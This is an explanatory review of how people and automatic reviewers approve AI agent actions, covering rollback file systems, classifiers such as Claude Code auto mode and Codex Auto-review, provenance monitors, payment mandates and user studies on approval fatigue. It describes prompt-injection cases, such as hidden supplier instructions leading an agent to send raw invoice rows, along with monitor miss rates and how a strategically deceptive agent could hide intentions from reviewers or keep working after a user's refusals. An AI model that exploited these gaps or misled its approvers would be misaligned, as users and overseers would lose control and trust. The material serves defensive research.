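A confirmed blockchain transfer is practically irreversible, whereas a user can often restore a file, depending on how well they prepared. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected in which the outcome is known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, to improve those odds. The agent works on what looks like the normal disk, but its changes go into separate storage. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent has added, altered, moved or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes, which the agent can't do itself. Disclosing a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a program reads a sensitive file.

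YoloFS moves the user's main decision about "python3 setup.py" to after the script has run in isolation, when the user can review its changes to the files. A wallet simulator can only predict a transaction's effects.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task but were still held for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual approval prompts (99%) and interrupted the user less. Self-correction helps against mistakes and hostile software, but a misaligned agent would have no reason to reverse damage it intended. The method also can't recall an email or a payment that has left the computer.

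A second system can review actions before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and unsafe, doing much of the reviewing that users otherwise do. Finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a personal blog post, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own text, because the agent is the model under review. The classifier therefore judges *P* without reading the agent's version of *D*.

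Anthropic says auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a company test, far more than the human testers did. It may still have little information about setup.py if the script came with the project and wasn't written by the agent. Auto mode suspends any permission rule known to allow arbitrary code, which reduces the related danger of standing authority.

### Should the agent explain its own request?

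Removing the agent's text from the classifier's input raises the question of whether human approvers should see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues for descriptions that come from outside the agent. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

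The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The action is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from, and an agent following the hidden instructions can't be relied on to mention that source.

Hossain and colleagues therefore use a monitor that records each action with its actual inputs and effects, and ignores the agent's account. When the agent creates a file *z*′ from inputs *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>k</sub>, the monitor gives the new file the ancestry of them all:

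*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*<sub>k</sub>),

where *L* is the set of sources behind a file. The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and states that the attachment derives from raw invoice rows. If the monitor lacks evidence about a source, it reports the gap and does not assume that the action is safe.

In the invoice case, the monitor has to identify what kind of operation produced a file as well as which data it came from, because a file of totals also derives from the raw rows. In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would have seen no warning about the 13 it missed. When the monitor blocked every action it flagged or couldn't assess, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

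AWS, on the other side of the debate, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the likely consequences. In the Codex request, for example, the agent had written a script to change one word. The script checked whether a file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt displayed the script accurately, but many users would have struggled to read it.

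The effect of that script can be shown on one line, with the file's name and its text before and after the change. Software can produce this line by running the command in isolation, without input from the agent. Approvers therefore have an alternative to reading raw commands or trusting the agent's description.

The agent's stated purpose is harder to replace. It is most useful against honest errors, which are the most common failure. A user who asked for an archive and reads that the agent is about to delete the files can catch the mistake before it does any harm. The stated purpose is least reliable when someone, or the agent itself, is working against the user, because a redirected or misaligned agent can give a harmless purpose for a harmful action.

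An opinion article on Habr, a technology site, proposes generating the review screen directly from the data the user will approve and placing the model's explanation beside it. The article uses material from a cryptocurrency company with such a design, but the proposal makes sense on its own merits. The screen should also label the explanation as the agent's and show the recorded effects first, because a reader who has already accepted a plausible reason may check the effects less closely.

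### Signed mandates for agent payments

Payment companies are turning this separation into standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, is developing specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for proving what a user authorised. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that existing payment systems assume a human is present at checkout, whereas an agent's user may consent in advance. Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than $200, according to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026).

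AP2 uses a Checkout Mandate to show the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate to show the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. The merchant first signs the order, including the goods and price, and both mandates then include its hash, so a thief who steals a Payment Mandate can't use it for a different order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related commerce standard, requires software to verify the merchant's signature before showing the order to the user, so the agent can't alter the price without detection.

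When the user is present, the Trusted Surface displays the finished order for approval, and the display has to match what the user is approving. In a sample request for a $150 rabbit in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent supplies one block of data for the confirmation screen and another containing the mandates. The two agree in the example, but a Trusted Surface that didn't check this would recreate the gap between *D* and *P* that the thieves used at Bybit. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists a faithful display among the security requirements that a system built on AP2 can fail to meet.

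When the user is absent, the agent works under an open mandate. The user signs limits in advance instead of a particular order, and the agent later signs the order with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check the order *P* against the user's limits *G*. A wallet's guard checks a payload in the same way, but here the user approves a new *G* for each task. If the checking software doesn't recognise a limit, it treats that limit as failed. One sample mandate allows one pair of trainers from one shop and expires after an hour, whereas the approvals at Drift had no end date.

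The user's screen now describes *G*, and no human sees *P* before the purchase. This fits poorly with the European rule on dynamic linking, which requires the payer to know the amount and the payee, because an open mandate may leave both undecided.

Signed limits also restrict the damage without ensuring a good purchase. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. A user who allows any running shoes under $200 may end up with a bad pair for $199 in a validly signed purchase. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so they built their own test system, and it isn't yet known how well ordinary shoppers set these limits.

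Repeated purchases are also a problem. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to use one open mandate for several overlapping orders, and payment companies may reject such orders but don't have to. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, preventing these orders depends on the payment companies' optional check.

They can make that check only if they know about the earlier orders. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look valid to the shop, even if the fourth takes the total over the limit. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, proposed a shared record of the user's instructions in a September 2026 draft framework. This record could work like the single spending budget that Syed and colleagues designed for exchanges, if it counts each order before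 the next one goes through.

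## How people respond to approval requests from AI agents

A signed spending limit lets a shopper decide once, in advance. Many agents instead ask for approval as they work, and their users usually say yes. One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Another is that the requests don't include enough usable information for even a careful reader to judge the action. Developers can reduce fatigue by asking less often, but that doesn't make uninformative requests any easier to judge.

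Companies mostly talk about approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named it as a core weakness of confirmation requests.

### Approval in reported accidents

Both problems appear in the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 reports, including the 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information, as in the setup.py example. Six reports are in both groups.

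Many users in the 80 cases had opted out of approval requests. Because nobody was asked, the cases aren't evidence that people approve harmful actions when asked. Zhong and colleagues attribute the opting out to the number of requests, but they also think uninformative requests push users towards allowing everything. Users gain little from reading requests if they can't tell good ones from bad ones.

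Public reports can't show how common these failures are. People post about a deleted home directory but not about a request they read and refused, so there is no refusal rate to compare. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, though the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and then reviewed the agent's labels for the rest.

### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

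Of the participants, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at requests they had not expected. This is a sensible way to spend limited attention, but it only works if dangerous requests look dangerous. A request to run setup.py, for example, would get little scrutiny.

More information did not always help either. Many agents display their reasoning as they work, but 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped it or read less of it because of lack of time, fatigue or information overload. More than half (52.3%) checked the result after the agent had finished. Checking afterward is easier when the job is small, as it was for most of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

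One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since some tools use past decisions to predict what a user will allow.

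The 47.7% figure for careful reading is self-reported, and the sample came from professional contacts and social media. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

### Asking each time, automatic review and standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach.

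Participants in one group approved or refused every action themselves. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Every request described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount.

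The group with rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% in the group with automatic review and 59.6% in the group that decided everything. After adjustment, the gap between the rules group and the group that decided everything was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the automatic review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

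The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to be made during the simulated day. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. The table gives the share of requests each group approved.

| Action beyond the assigned task | Every action | Automatic review first | User's own rules |
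|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

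The last column overstates the difference, because participants who had chosen "never" saw no request to refuse. That doesn't explain the whole result, since counting every rule, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the group that wrote rules, against 40% in the group that decided everything. Yan's data do not show why. One untested explanation is that people who have just written rules assume that anything reaching them has already passed a check.

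Participants who saw 18 requests approved a smaller share of the overreaching ones than those who saw about ten, which fits poorly with a simple account of fatigue. But the whole study took around 11 minutes, too short to cause the exhaustion that a working day of requests might.

Missing information isn't an obvious explanation either, since the requests described each action accurately. Some participants may have wanted the extras. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, but many people would welcome an assistant's phone call to the airport. The stakes were also invented, so nobody's bank records or money were at risk, and a participant who approved the lounge pass did not pay for it.

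One flaw in the design is that Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment, to make up the numbers. Excluding them leaves a similar gap, 25.0 points, between the rules group and the group that decided everything. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

### Showing the consequences of a whole workflow

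An approval request can describe an agent's next step accurately and still hide the sequence of actions that step completes. For example, an agent asked for permission to send an auditor a file it had built from private invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch such cases when the interface shows them how the steps connect.

They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

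| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact inputs, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instructions and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
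| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the consequence display showed the file's origin and destination in one statement directly above the decision buttons. It did not label the transfer a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the transfer with the user's instructions. They could check the statement by opening the log entries behind it.

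Decisions clearly improved from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly because of the added facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the conventional request. Organising the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop of 8.3 points, but this drop is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

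The display did not help with the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of intermediate steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the display. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

The better interfaces also required more effort from reviewers. The median decision took twice as long with the consequence display as with the conventional request, and reviewers refused slightly more legitimate requests. This increase in refusals matters a great deal when unsafe requests are rare. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, reviewers using the consequence display would refuse about 19 additional legitimate requests for each unsafe approval they avoided.

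These rates probably would not hold in real use. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they would have learned to expect trouble, and the scenarios were invented, so they had nothing to lose. The statements they read were also always correct, as were the explanations in Qin and Duan's wallet experiment. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether reviewers notice.

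### How often users approve

Developers have much larger samples. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. It sees these high rates as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. For comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though, because most requests are harmless. Let *b* be the share of requests that are dangerous and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who approves every harmless request has an approval rate of

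1 − *bc*.

If *b* is 1%, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who catches nothing approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the real requests it received. The comparison with plans has a similar problem, because a plan is a draft and a user who rejects it may only want something changed.

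Measuring *c* requires inserting dangerous requests and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it caused no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct measurement of fatigue among the 2026 studies, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Unless the researchers fixed how many requests each tester saw before the dangerous one, testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner, and they might have missed the dangerous command at any point. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not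 protecting their own code. Anthropic published the figures to support making its automatic reviewer the default.

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule lets the agent run any Python program, including setup.py, without asking.

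### What replaced asking every time

Developers now try to handle most agent actions without asking a person. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work on certain files but can't reach the rest of the computer or, usually, the internet. The agent asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Under the manual settings described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

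OpenAI added an automatic reviewer for agent actions that would go outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

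The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that about 7% of conversations in this mode are interrupted at least once. The reviewer can open the files a command refers to before deciding, so it could read setup.py when a busy user would not.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their reviewers. In the table, an overeager action is one that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

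| Reviewer | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Missed 0.7% |
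| Codex Auto-review | The same, with deletion and tampering included | Missed 9.8% |

The 17% comes from the most realistic test but also the smallest, with only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. It might, for instance, treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Human approvers make a related mistake when they approve a familiar type of action without checking the scope of the specific action.

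Outside tests offer mixed evidence on how much protection the reviewers add. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Improvements made during that work cut the miss rate of Claude Code's reviewer from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against agents in auto mode. But with permissions bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer.

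Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

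### Fatigue or missing information

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for the effect of fatigue by comparing two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends a person five approval requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The person reads all five carefully, but when there are five hundred, they are approving by habit by the three-hundredth. The safeguard that sends more requests therefore protects less. The paper does not test this on people, though the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports it.

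In the same experiment, fatigue during a session seems to explain only a small share of the approvals. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early in a session. If every tester had been as alert as those who saw it early, the overall refusal rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, in which case fatigue explains more than the decline within a session.

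The best evidence that people approve unsafe requests because they lack information comes from Hossain and colleagues. All their volunteers judged the same number of requests, so fatigue can't easily explain why one group approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones and another 24.2%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected what an agent had produced, so simple inattention is not a good explanation for why they never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, including those where they missed more.

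Deliberate deception makes approval requests even harder to judge. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that participants were widely susceptible to deception by compromised agents. Attackers could also exploit fatigue and deception together. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

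People's expectations may matter as much as either explanation. Anthropic's testers saw a command that was clearly dangerous to anyone who could read it, but it came after a run of harmless requests. Half the requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw were unsafe, and they refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the least informative interface. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison, but people who rarely see a bad request have less reason to look for one. The mix of requests from real agents is much closer to the mix in Anthropic's test.

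An experiment could separate these causes by independently varying the number of requests and the information in them, while keeping harmful requests rare and giving participants something to lose. None of the 2026 studies did all of this.

Reducing the number of approval requests does not make the remaining ones easier to judge. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, with its sandbox, interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task on 112 simple file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code and 2.2 for Google's Gemini CLI. In their 11 tasks with hidden side effects, Codex asked the user for permission when the sandbox stopped a command, but the request did not show what damage the command would do.
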